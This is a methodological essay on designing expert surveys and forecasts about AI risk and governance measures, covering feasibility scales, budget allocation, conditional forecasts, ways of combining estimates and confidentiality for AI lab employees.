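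Experts can also give a measure different chances of being adopted because they have different versions of it in mind. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum on American law, a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing advanced models would almost certainly need new legislation, but the government might achieve some of the same goals under existing laws, such as the Defense Production Act and export controls. One expert might give "licensing" a 5% chance because Congress seems unlikely to act, while another gives it 20% because a president could do part of it alone. A question about political feasibility needs to specify who would adopt the measure, in what form and by when.

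### Removing constraints by instruction

The simplest way to stop experts from filtering their answers is to tell them not to. The Peregrine interviewers did this by asking for options that seemed too costly or politically infeasible. In its survey on when AI will match human abilities, AI Impacts similarly told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Uuk and colleagues went further and told their experts to imagine that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. An expert who thought lobbyists would block mandatory audits could still say that audits would work. The instruction separates effect from political feasibility, but it also hides real differences between measures. One measure might work tolerably under a weak regulator, while another works only under an excellent one. Experts who assume an excellent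 regulator may score both the same, although a government with a weak regulator should prefer the first. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their results may overstate what some measures would achieve in practice.

Their respondents also struggled to keep to the assumption. In written comments, experts said that the value of a risk assessment depended heavily on who carried it out, that auditors might lack independence or expertise, and that outside assessments could become "rubber stamps". A competent regulator would prevent these failures, so the instruction had told respondents to ignore them. Some experts may have lowered their ratings because of these doubts and others may not have, which makes the ratings harder to interpret.

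A team can ask experts to rate each measure twice, first assuming good execution and then as they expect it to be carried out. If audits score 4.5 and 2.5, while incident reporting scores 3.8 and 3.5, the experts think audits depend much more on good execution. Rating 27 measures twice would lengthen an already long survey, so it may be better to ask for both ratings only for the ten or so measures that matter most.

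### Agreement scales

Many surveys ask respondents how far they agree with a statement. This is quick and lets researchers compare many measures, but respondents can agree without giving anything up. A funder who can afford only five of the 50 practices in Schuett and colleagues' 2023 survey learns little from respondents who approved of nearly all of them.

Agreement is also a poor measure of the size of an effect. Uuk and colleagues asked whether each measure "would effectively reduce" a given risk. An expert could strongly agree both for a measure that cuts the risk by 3% and for one that cuts it by 30%. Before the main survey, 15 conference attendees had rated an earlier list of 37 measures on a scale up to "extremely effective". No measure received that rating from a majority. The high agreement in the main survey is therefore compatible with modest effects.

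Agreement scales are more useful for a controversial option if the statements spell out its conditions. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts about 98 statements on thresholds, meaning predefined points at which a company or government should do more to control an AI system. Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part, though not all of them answered every question. Four of the statements concerned pausing development:

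| Statement, shortened | Average agreement (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds should help determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Companies should pause if a model exceeds a capability threshold and they lack adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Red lines should help determine whether to pause development | 0.93 |
| Companies should pause if a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |

A capability threshold here is a level of ability that would be dangerous without adequate safeguards, while a red line is an ability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards. Agreement with a pause rises as the trigger becomes more serious. A single survey statement such as "companies should pause AI development" would not have shown this, and the result would have depended on which trigger each respondent imagined.

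Part of the rise may come from wording. An expert who prefers another tool for deciding on pauses could reject capability thresholds and still favour pausing. About 138 people answered the two statements about what thresholds are for, but only about 116 answered the two about what companies should do. People who disliked the idea of thresholds may have been more likely to quit before the later questions, which would raise the average.

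The word "should" also lets respondents ignore politics. The experts in the thresholds survey agreed fairly strongly (1.14) that countries should set their thresholds in similar ways. This would be hard to achieve, and the survey did not ask whether governments would do it. Another statement was that thresholds should be enforceable by government authorities. Schuett, Choi and colleagues note that respondents may have read this either as a description of a good threshold or as a call for new legal powers. An expert who wanted clear thresholds but no new powers could reasonably have agreed or disagreed.

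### Separate scales for desirability and feasibility

In 1970, Murray Turoff proposed a version of the Delphi method for policy questions. A policy Delphi is meant to bring out the strongest opposing views and the reasons for them, whereas an ordinary Delphi study is often meant to bring experts' estimates closer together. Participants rate each option's desirability and feasibility on separate scales, so an expert who wants licensing but thinks it has no chance of being adopted can record both opinions.

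The most informative options are those whose desirability and feasibility ratings diverge. An ordinary list of recommendations would omit options that experts find desirable but infeasible. Options that they find feasible but undesirable also matter, because a government may be about to adopt something that most experts consider a mistake. However, AI measures need more than one feasibility scale, because a single scale mixes technical and political obstacles. A low score for a treaty that limits training runs could mean that nobody knows how to verify it or that the large powers would refuse to sign. More research might solve the verification problem but would do little to persuade those powers to sign.

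In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on the reliability and security of AI into 105 areas and asked experts to rate the ones they knew, from 1 to 5, on importance and tractability. For importance, experts rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The researchers then multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score for "promise", which they used to rank the areas. They invited 515 people, and 53 responded.

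Forecasting which new abilities will appear as models grow came first, with 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, a product of 21.25. Six of the top ten areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities. The most useful result for a large funder is the rating of access control and interface hardening, which means restricting who can reach an AI system and making its entry points harder to attack. This work scored 4.75 for importance, the same as tests of deception, which came third overall, but only 2.75 for tractability, a product of about 13. Experts rated several other security projects similarly, including protecting the supply chain and the keys that guard a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

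A single rating would have made these projects look mediocre. Because O'Brien and colleagues kept the two scales separate, they could recommend the projects to funders able to spend more than $10 million over two to five years. However, they did not ask how much progress $100 million would buy, so a large funder knows the small budget is too little but can't tell how much would be enough.

The combined score needs more caution. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the area would have fallen to sixth place. Multiplying the ratings is also a problem because the scales start at 1. An area with the highest importance and the lowest possible tractability still gets 5 points out of 25, although a funder with $10 million should give nothing to a project that $10 million cannot advance. O'Brien and colleagues also say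 they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both scales, but two of their top 15 have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50.

Uuk and colleagues measured technical feasibility by adding "not feasible" as an answer to the question about effectiveness, rather than by using a separate scale. The answer was for cases where the science was not mature enough to implement a measure robustly. At least 91% of the experts judged every measure technically feasible, in the sense that they did not choose this answer, so the figure would include anyone who answered "I don't know". An expert who thought a measure was not yet feasible but would work very well once the technology matured could not record both views.

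The written comments were less optimistic. Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility. Some of them doubted that anyone could yet forecast a model's risks before training it, and others thought techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a model were too new to rely on. People from industry, who would know most about implementation, made up 17% of those invited but only 8% (six people) of those who answered.

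Checking customers' identities before giving them access to powerful models received the most "not feasible" answers (9%). Banks have made such checks for decades, so it seems unlikely that respondents were objecting to immature science. Some may have chosen "not feasible" to express practical or political doubts because the survey gave them no other way to do so.

### Choosing a few measures

A limit on the number of choices forces experts to set priorities. After the ratings, Uuk and colleagues asked each expert to pick the ten measures out of 27 that together would reduce risk most. Almost two thirds included independent audits before deployment. The choices mostly matched the ratings, with audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and risk assessments before deployment near the top of both lists. A ban on high-stakes uses ranked higher in the combinations than in the ratings,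 while access for outside researchers ranked lower, perhaps because it adds less when a company already has auditors. Uuk and colleagues caution that these differences may only reflect inconsistent answers to a long survey.

Letting experts choose up to ten of 27 measures is generous. If every expert had picked ten at random, each measure would have appeared on about 37% of the lists. Uuk and colleagues recommend eight priority measures, each of which appeared on more than 40%. A measure just above that mark was therefore only slightly more popular than average, although audits clearly stood out. A limit of three would have separated the leading measures better but revealed almost nothing about the rest.

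Counts of how often experts chose each measure also don't show which measures they chose together. One person in the earlier conference survey wrote that audits are powerful only if someone has defined acceptable risk and can block models that fail. For that expert, audits and binding risk limits are much more valuable together than apart. If half of the experts chose both and half chose neither, each measure would get 50%, just as it would if half chose only audits and the other half only limits. Researchers can distinguish these cases by also reporting how often experts chose each combination.

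### Dividing a fixed budget

Experts can also divide a fixed sum, such as an imaginary $100 million, among the options. This shows how strongly they prefer one option to another. If an expert gives $80 million to security research and $5 million to each of four other fields, the split shows a clear priority that ticking all five would not.

Averaging the experts' allocations can mislead too. If half of the experts give everything to security and half give everything to testing, the average is an even split that none of them proposed. Some projects need a minimum sum. If a secure data centre costs $200 million, a sensible expert with $100 million to allocate will give it nothing, however valuable it would be. The team should therefore state what each option costs, or repeat the exercise with a larger budget.

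Asking experts to allocate a budget in dollars works better for research grants than for laws. Licensing might cost a government little money but use up much of its time and goodwill, and an expert who allocates $10 million to "licensing" has presumably paid for a campaign rather than the law. For laws, a more realistic limit is the number a government could pass. Asking experts to choose two bills for the next parliamentary session would force them to consider political feasibility without estimating it as a percentage.

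A survey can ask about funding without setting a budget. Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022 for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* and received 107 responses. The survey asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI accident" but less specific than a particular project. Comparable goals in global health would be better malaria vaccines or higher literacy. Respondents did not have to stay within a total, so they could favour all 53.

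Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey, and a funder does want a judgement that takes everything into account. But the answers are hard to update because they combine all five questions. One of the people behind the survey later wrote that Rethink Priorities had collected the answers before the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and other events opened various "policy windows". If respondents rated a goal poorly because no politician was interested, their rating may have been out of date within months, whereas it might still be right if they thought the goal would not reduce risk. The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders on which fields most needed more resources will be hard to update for the same reason.

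### Political feasibility and slowing development in the surveys

Three of these surveys can be compared on whether they covered political feasibility and the most politically difficult option, slowing or stopping AI development.

| Survey | Political feasibility | Slowing or halting development |
|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | No; respondents assumed that the law required each measure | Only a halt when a model crosses a limit set by a third party |
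| O'Brien and colleagues | No; the list left out governance and policy | No |
| Schuett, Choi and colleagues | No | Pauses when a model exceeds a threshold or crosses a red line |

None of the three measured political feasibility. The public announcement of the Rethink Priorities survey mentions no separate question about feasibility and does not list the 53 goals. Rethink Priorities at first shared the folder of results only on request, then opened it to anyone with the link, subject to a policy on sharing.

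Uuk and colleagues' first list of 37 measures included one that would have slowed development, "preventing capability jumps". Developers would not deploy models far more capable than any existing one, and would increase the computing power used for training only in steps, for example by no more than three times each. The 15 conference attendees did not place this measure among their five lowest, but it is missing from the final list of 27. Some of the 76 experts in the main survey still wrote that they preferred measures that slow the introduction of powerful AI. An open comment box can therefore recover some of what a list leaves out, but only from people who choose to write in it.

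These gaps exist even though people had proposed stopping. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the literature, lists temporary and permanent pauses among the policies that other writers have proposed. The surveys provide some evidence that experts accept a halt when a particular model proves dangerous, but none about whether they would support a general halt. The lack of such a recommendation in the surveys therefore doesn't show that experts rejected it.

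### The case for and against unconstrained questions

The main argument for asking experts to ignore political feasibility is that it can change faster than anyone can prepare. A government that decides to license AI developers after a serious accident will want a draft law within weeks, and it will get a better one if experts have already worked out what to license and how to detect evasion. If earlier studies discarded licensing as unrealistic, nobody may have done this work. AI experts are also not especially qualified to predict what legislatures will do. When an engineer drops an option for political reasons without saying so, the study loses a technical opinion because of a political forecast made by a non-expert.

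However, unconstrained questions tend to produce wish lists without trade-offs. An expert who can assume a perfect regulator also has no reason to explain who would enforce a proposal. The resulting list can include both a treaty between hostile powers and a software tool that two people could build in a few months. Pursuing infeasible proposals can also alienate officials, who may not come to the next meeting after hearing several of them.

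These objections apply mainly to using the answers as a ranking, so it is probably best to begin without constraints and add them later. The order matters because an expert who has just divided a small budget will tend to keep thinking on that scale. An interviewer can first ask for the most effective measures, whatever their cost or political chances, and then ask, for each one, what it would cost, whether anyone knows how to do it, who would have to agree and how likely they are to, and whether the expert would want it.

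It also helps to ask what would change an option's political chances. Suppose an expert gives a licensing law a 5% chance of passing in the next two years. When asked why, the expert says the chance is about 1% without a serious accident and 40% after one, and puts the chance of such an accident at about 10%. This breakdown gives almost the same total (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%), but it leads to different advice. Lobbying for the law now would probably waste money, but it might be well worth paying two lawyers to draft it and keep it up to date, so that it is ready if an accident happens.

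## Estimating how much an intervention would reduce risk

Agreement ratings don't measure the size of an effect, and a minister deciding whether a licensing law is worth its cost needs something more like "it would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 4% to 3%". Experts can give such estimates, which are easier to compare and criticise than ratings. The estimates are still opinions, though, and two of them are comparable only if both experts answered the same question.

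### Writing the question

The question has to specify the harm, the period, the measure and the comparison world, meaning what would happen without the measure.

The definition of harm can change an estimate more than anything else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed the institute's panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 1% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) by 2030 if AI progressed rapidly, and 0.08% if it progressed slowly. In MIT's Delphi study, experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities alone at 21.5%, but that study counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is far more likely than 800 million deaths.

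Even a sum of money can be ambiguous. One MIT participant wrote that AI-assisted scams already cost far more than the catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, apparently having divided the question's $100 billion threshold by the five years it covered. Another expert who expected the same losses from scams but took $100 billion to mean the damage from one event would give a much lower probability. The question should specify whether the amount is for a single event, a year or the whole period.

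The question also needs to define the intervention precisely, as in questions about political feasibility, and be equally precise about what would happen without it. "Without an audit law" could mean that companies keep their current practices, or that they make whatever changes they would have made without the law. Under the second reading, an expert who thinks most companies will soon hire auditors voluntarily will see little benefit in a law that requires it.

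Another MIT participant asked whether to judge harm in absolute terms or as "a causal contrast" with a world without AI, and gave a medical example. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate this for certain groups, who then miss out on transplants and die waiting. Compared with an accurate blood test, the formula leads to more deaths. But the blood test is expensive, and if these patients' insurance wouldn't pay for it, the formula may have done them much less harm than it appears to in that comparison.

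A question that covers all this might read: "Suppose that from January 2028 US law requires an independent audit before a company releases a model above a stated size, and that a regulator enforces this law about as well as bank regulators enforce banking rules. What is the probability that AI causes a single event that kills more than 100,000 people before the end of 2032? What would that probability be if companies faced only today's laws?"

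The researchers can then subtract the estimated risk with the intervention from the estimated risk without it. They should report the reduction both in percentage points and as a share of the original risk. If audits lower one expert's estimate from 20% to 15% and another's from 0.4% to 0.3%, both experts think audits would remove a quarter of the risk. The reduction in percentage points is 50 times larger for the first expert only because that expert's original estimate is 50 times higher.

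A single threshold can also miss a benefit. An emergency plan that reduces the deaths in an epidemic from 900,000 to 200,000 does not change the probability of more than 100,000 deaths. Researchers can capture this benefit by asking for a distribution, in which the expert divides 100 percentage points among several levels of harm. But an unsure expert may put a few points on every level just because it is listed, and even a few points is a high probability for a catastrophe.

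### The MIT Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used distributions of this kind. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI risk or governance. MIT's team could track 826 of its invitations, and 163 of these (20%) led to a completed survey. Others joined through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form, and these routes have no response rate. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for AI systems' lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm.

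For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 points among five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, it was at least 5% for all 24 and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

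| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The fall from 18 risks to five is less dramatic than it sounds, because it depends on the 10% threshold. AI pursuing its own goals ends up just below 10% and the centralisation of power just above, but they are well within each other's margin of error. MIT's team describes 10% as a reference level for comparing the risks and warns that small changes to the definitions of harm could move a risk across it.

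A funder also can't use the differences between the scenarios to work out what any intervention would achieve. The team kept the description of pragmatic mitigations to one sentence because it worried that details, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people's answers. It acknowledges that experts may therefore have imagined different policies, such as better software filters or a new regulator.

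The definition of "pragmatic" also excludes costly measures, and experts who tested the survey beforehand took the word to mean realistic near-term steps. The 12% that remains for dangerous capabilities is therefore what experts expect after pragmatic measures, and a moratorium on training larger models could leave much less. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that a catastrophic risk that nobody can mitigate might call for a moratorium or restrictions on deployment. It also proposes a separate Delphi study of how well particular mitigations would work.

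The charts in MIT's *Delphi findings* rank the risks by how much pragmatic mitigations reduce their average severity. This ranking does not reliably show which risks are easiest to reduce, because the reductions are all similar, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, and risks that start higher have more room to fall. Expressing each reduction as a share of the original risk partly corrects for the different starting points. By that measure, competition between developers or states falls the most of the five risks in the table, which is odd, since pragmatic measures seem unlikely to stop a race between rivals. Perhaps some of the 68 experts in that area imagined an international agreement that others would not have called pragmatic.

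The absolute probabilities may be too high. MIT's team notes that its participants specialise in AI risk and have no record as forecasters, that worried people may have been keener to volunteer, and that each person judged the area they had spent most time thinking about. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. The five levels may also have pushed the estimates up. Even exposure to toxic content got at least a 5% chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations, although one participant wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause one.

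Readers also can't calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe from the 18 probabilities, and the study did not include a question about it. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the categories overlap (a pathogen designed with AI could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon), and the same few bad futures may account for most of the probability in every category. The chance of at least one catastrophe could then be little higher than the 21.5% for the largest risk.

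Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design. The paper lists 188 authors, most of whom had been participants, and two of the 188 work at the bank. According to the paper, the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. A bank has no obvious interest in whether the estimate for dangerous capabilities is 12% or 8%, so this seems a small concern compared with the vagueness of the scenario.

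### Estimates for particular measures

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes an early attempt to estimate the effects of specific policies numerically. Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development, held a two-day workshop with about 20 AI specialists and experienced forecasters. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030. Participants identified developments that would make each scenario more likely, matched those developments with policies and forecast the policies' effects. They were most optimistic about export controls on AI models and about restricting outside access to models so that people couldn't use them to build better AI.

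Some questions were about intermediate outcomes, which are easier to forecast than catastrophes. For example, the median forecast was a 51% or 68% chance, depending on hardware policies, that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. Readers still have to estimate how much danger each extra developer adds. The forecasts were also fragile because only five or six people answered the average question, and Metaculus itself described them as having "low to moderate resilience".

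The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* had a larger panel and a much narrower question. Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for a series of hypothetical AI capabilities, and for some of these with safeguards in place.

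| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove 68% of the total risk in this scenario (from 1.25% to 0.4%), or 89% of the risk that the AI capability added. Both figures are correct, but an advocate of safeguards will probably quote only the second. The 0.4% estimate also assumes a whole package of safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary mentions measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. Its memo on the same study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, adds that the most advanced models would have to be proprietary. This would stop companies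 from publishing such models for anyone to download, and is probably the most controversial part of the package. A government willing to pass only the screening law can't rely on the 0.4% estimate.

This comparison is still much closer to what a policymaker needs than the MIT one is. It covers one kind of harmful event in one year, specifies the measures, and assumes the same AI capability with and without them.

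The panel was less successful at predicting that capability. Experts thought the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, and most participants did not expect this before 2030. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to an article on Wish Pittsburgh. By April 2025, FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched such a team. The experts would not necessarily now estimate the risk at 1.5%, because learning that AI passed the test so early could also lead them to decide that the test is a poor guide to what a terrorist could do in a laboratory.

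The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports on a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also said that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, they would expect the risk of an outbreak to double. Asking forecasters how a possible trial result would change their estimates lets researchers update an estimate of harm once a trial's results are known, without waiting for an epidemic.

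### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some event happens or some measure is adopted. Experts' forecasts of the chance of a catastrophe if a law passes and if it doesn't can differ by more or less than the law's actual effect, even if every expert reasons perfectly, because governments don't pass laws at random.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a visible AI incident, such as an attack that shuts down a city's hospitals. After an incident, there is a 60% chance that the government passes a licensing law, and the risk of a later catastrophe without the law is 10%. If things stay calm, there is only a 10% chance that the law passes, and the risk without it is 2%. The law halves the risk in both cases. Out of 10,000 possible futures, we would expect:

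| | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, law passes | 1,800 | 90 | 5% |
| Incident, no law | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| Calm, law passes | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| Calm, no law | 6,300 | 126 | 2% |
| **All futures with the law** | 2,500 | 97 | 3.9% |
| **All futures without the law** | 7,500 | 246 | 3.3% |

A catastrophe is more likely in futures where the law passes (3.9%) than in those where it doesn't (3.3%), even though the law halves the risk in every future. The futures with the law are riskier to begin with, because 72% of them have had an incident, compared with 16% of those without it. The law's effect is the difference between the risk if the government passed it in all 10,000 futures (2.2%) and the risk if it never did (4.4%).

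The 3.9% is still the right number for some purposes. An insurer who has been abroad for a year and hears only that the law has passed should raise their estimate of the risk, because the news suggests that there has been an incident. A legislator deciding how to vote already knows whether there has been an incident, and needs to know how the law would change the risk. If a survey asks only about the risk "if the law passes", some experts will answer the insurer's question and others the legislator's, and the researchers won't be able to tell which question each expert answered.

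The solution is to tell experts to assume that the law's adoption carries no information about anything else that affects the risk. For example, a survey could ask: "Imagine that on 1 January 2028 a lottery decides whether a licensing law takes effect. The result has nothing to do with how dangerous AI has become or how worried the government is, and everything before that date is the same either way. What is the probability of a catastrophe by the end of 2032 if the lottery selects the law? What is it if the lottery doesn't?" The lottery is unrealistic, and a few experts will object to it, but it makes clear what they should hold constant.

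Researchers can also ask experts to estimate the risk with and without the law, first assuming that an incident happens and then assuming that it doesn't, and weight the two sets of answers by 30% and 70%. This works if the incident comes before the government decides on the law. If the law could prevent the incident, the method misses part of its benefit, because it uses the same chance of an incident with and without the law.

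Published studies are open to the same problem to varying degrees. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing 10% of humanity by 2050 at 5% if AI progressed rapidly and 1% if it progressed slowly. A future with rapid progress probably also has fiercer competition and weaker rules, so a policy that only slowed progress might reduce the risk by less than those figures suggest. The institute claims only that its scenarios "partially identify" the added risk. Its biological study avoids one version of the problem by holding AI's capabilities constant, but an expert could still assume that governments that require DNA screening do so because someone has already attempted an attack.

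### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts estimate the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%. The mean is 9.6%, the median is 2% and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back into a probability, is about 2.3%. To calculate the last figure, researchers turn each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the five odds together, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability. A report could therefore put the risk at nearly one in ten or at one in fifty, depending on how it combines the same five answers.

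The three rules also react differently when one expert moves:

| Rule | Original answers | 40% becomes 80% | 0.1% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 17.6% | 9.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 3.3% | 0.9% |

The mean is defensible if any of the five experts might be right and there is no way to tell which. Someone who gives each an equal chance should act on 9.6%, because a one-in-five chance that the risk is 40% is itself alarming. But the mean counts the highest answer in full, even if that expert misread the question or typed 40 instead of 4.

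The median is better if some answers may be mistakes, or if the report is only meant to describe a typical expert. It doesn't reflect how worried the most worried experts are, so it is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on preventing an unlikely disaster.

The geometric mean of odds makes sense if the experts drew on different evidence and their answers differ by multiples. It gives the gap between 0.1% and 1% about as much weight as the gap between 1% and 10%, whereas the first gap barely changes the arithmetic mean. But very low answers can dominate it. A single answer of 0% makes the result zero whatever the other experts think, so researchers have to set a minimum answer in advance, and the choice of minimum affects the result.

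MIT's team reported means, while FRI and Metaculus reported medians. When most answers are low and a few are very high, as often happens with estimates of catastrophic risk, the mean can be several times the median. MIT's experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so the typical expert's estimate for dangerous capabilities may be well below 21.5%. The team has published its data, so anyone can calculate the medians.

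Researchers should calculate each expert's estimate of how much an intervention would reduce risk before combining the answers, and print the individual reductions beside the combined estimate. Suppose that one of the five experts above thinks a licensing law would halve the risk and the other four expect no effect. If the one who expects a reduction is the expert who answered 40%, the mean falls from 9.6% to 5.6%, as if the panel thought the law would remove about 40% of the risk, while the median stays at 2%. If it is instead the expert who answered 2%, the median falls from 2% to 1% and the mean hardly changes.

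## Choosing a confidentiality rule

An expert who thinks a licensing law would halve the risk of a catastrophe may give a smaller figure, or refuse to answer, for fear of who might find out. A lab employee may worry about a manager, a nonprofit director about the main funder, and a civil servant about a minister. Some people care more about what their colleagues would think than about anything an employer could do, and others only want to keep their names out of the newspapers. Researchers who promise "anonymity" without finding out whom participants fear can easily fail to protect them from those people.

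Confidentiality also affects the quality of the data. *Stakeholder Analysis of Community Distribution of Misoprostol in Lao PDR*, a study of a medicine programme in Laos, drew on interviews with staff of national and international agencies. The researchers decided not to reveal who had said what because they saw a significant risk that identifiable interviewees would not answer honestly. AI safety is a similarly small field, and many of its experts know one another and depend on a few employers and funders.

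### Pressures on laboratory staff

In May 2024, a Vox reporter described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quoted, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints the reply of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's shares. He admitted that its exit documents had contained such a provision and called this embarrassing.

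Within a week, OpenAI wrote to former employees to say it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from the ban on criticism, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The exceptions, according to NBC Los Angeles, were people whose agreements barred both sides from criticising each other. A researcher's promise of confidentiality doesn't release anyone from such a contract and only makes the company less likely to find out about a breach.

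On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns and that some of them feared retaliation. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism related to risk and to set up a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did. He worked at Google DeepMind, and the other four, who signed anonymously, worked at OpenAI. Thirteen people are too few to generalise from, but researchers who interview only people willing to be quoted by name will probably hear more from former employees than from current ones.

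California has since given lab employees some legal protection through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can report a violation of the act without retaliation, and employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents can also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must also send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Greenberg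 Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

These protections do very little for someone who takes part in an expert study. They apply to reports made to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, and a researcher at a university or nonprofit is neither. They also cover only reports of a violation or a specific danger, not opinions such as "governments should license companies like mine". Contractors, who often do safety testing for the labs, have no protection under the act even when they go to the authorities. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, although the employee can sue for damages. Researchers therefore shouldn't tell lab staff that whistleblower law covers an interview.

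Lab staff don't always need protection, however. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand of them published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", under their own names. It urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

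Signing was fairly safe, though. TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and a company can hardly punish an employee for agreeing with its chief executive. The statement also asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, a milder request than an actual slowdown. Researchers can't tell from the number of signatures how many signatories would have gone further, or how many signed partly because their bosses had. They can conclude that many lab employees would discuss tools for a slowdown on the record, but not that the same people would say openly that their own employer should stop training its next model.

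Employers also have reasons for caution. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their own companies to resist similar pressure. A company that has seen a competitor lose favour with the government may be nervous about any quotation of its staff criticising government policy, even if it agrees with the criticism.

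### Who learns what under each rule

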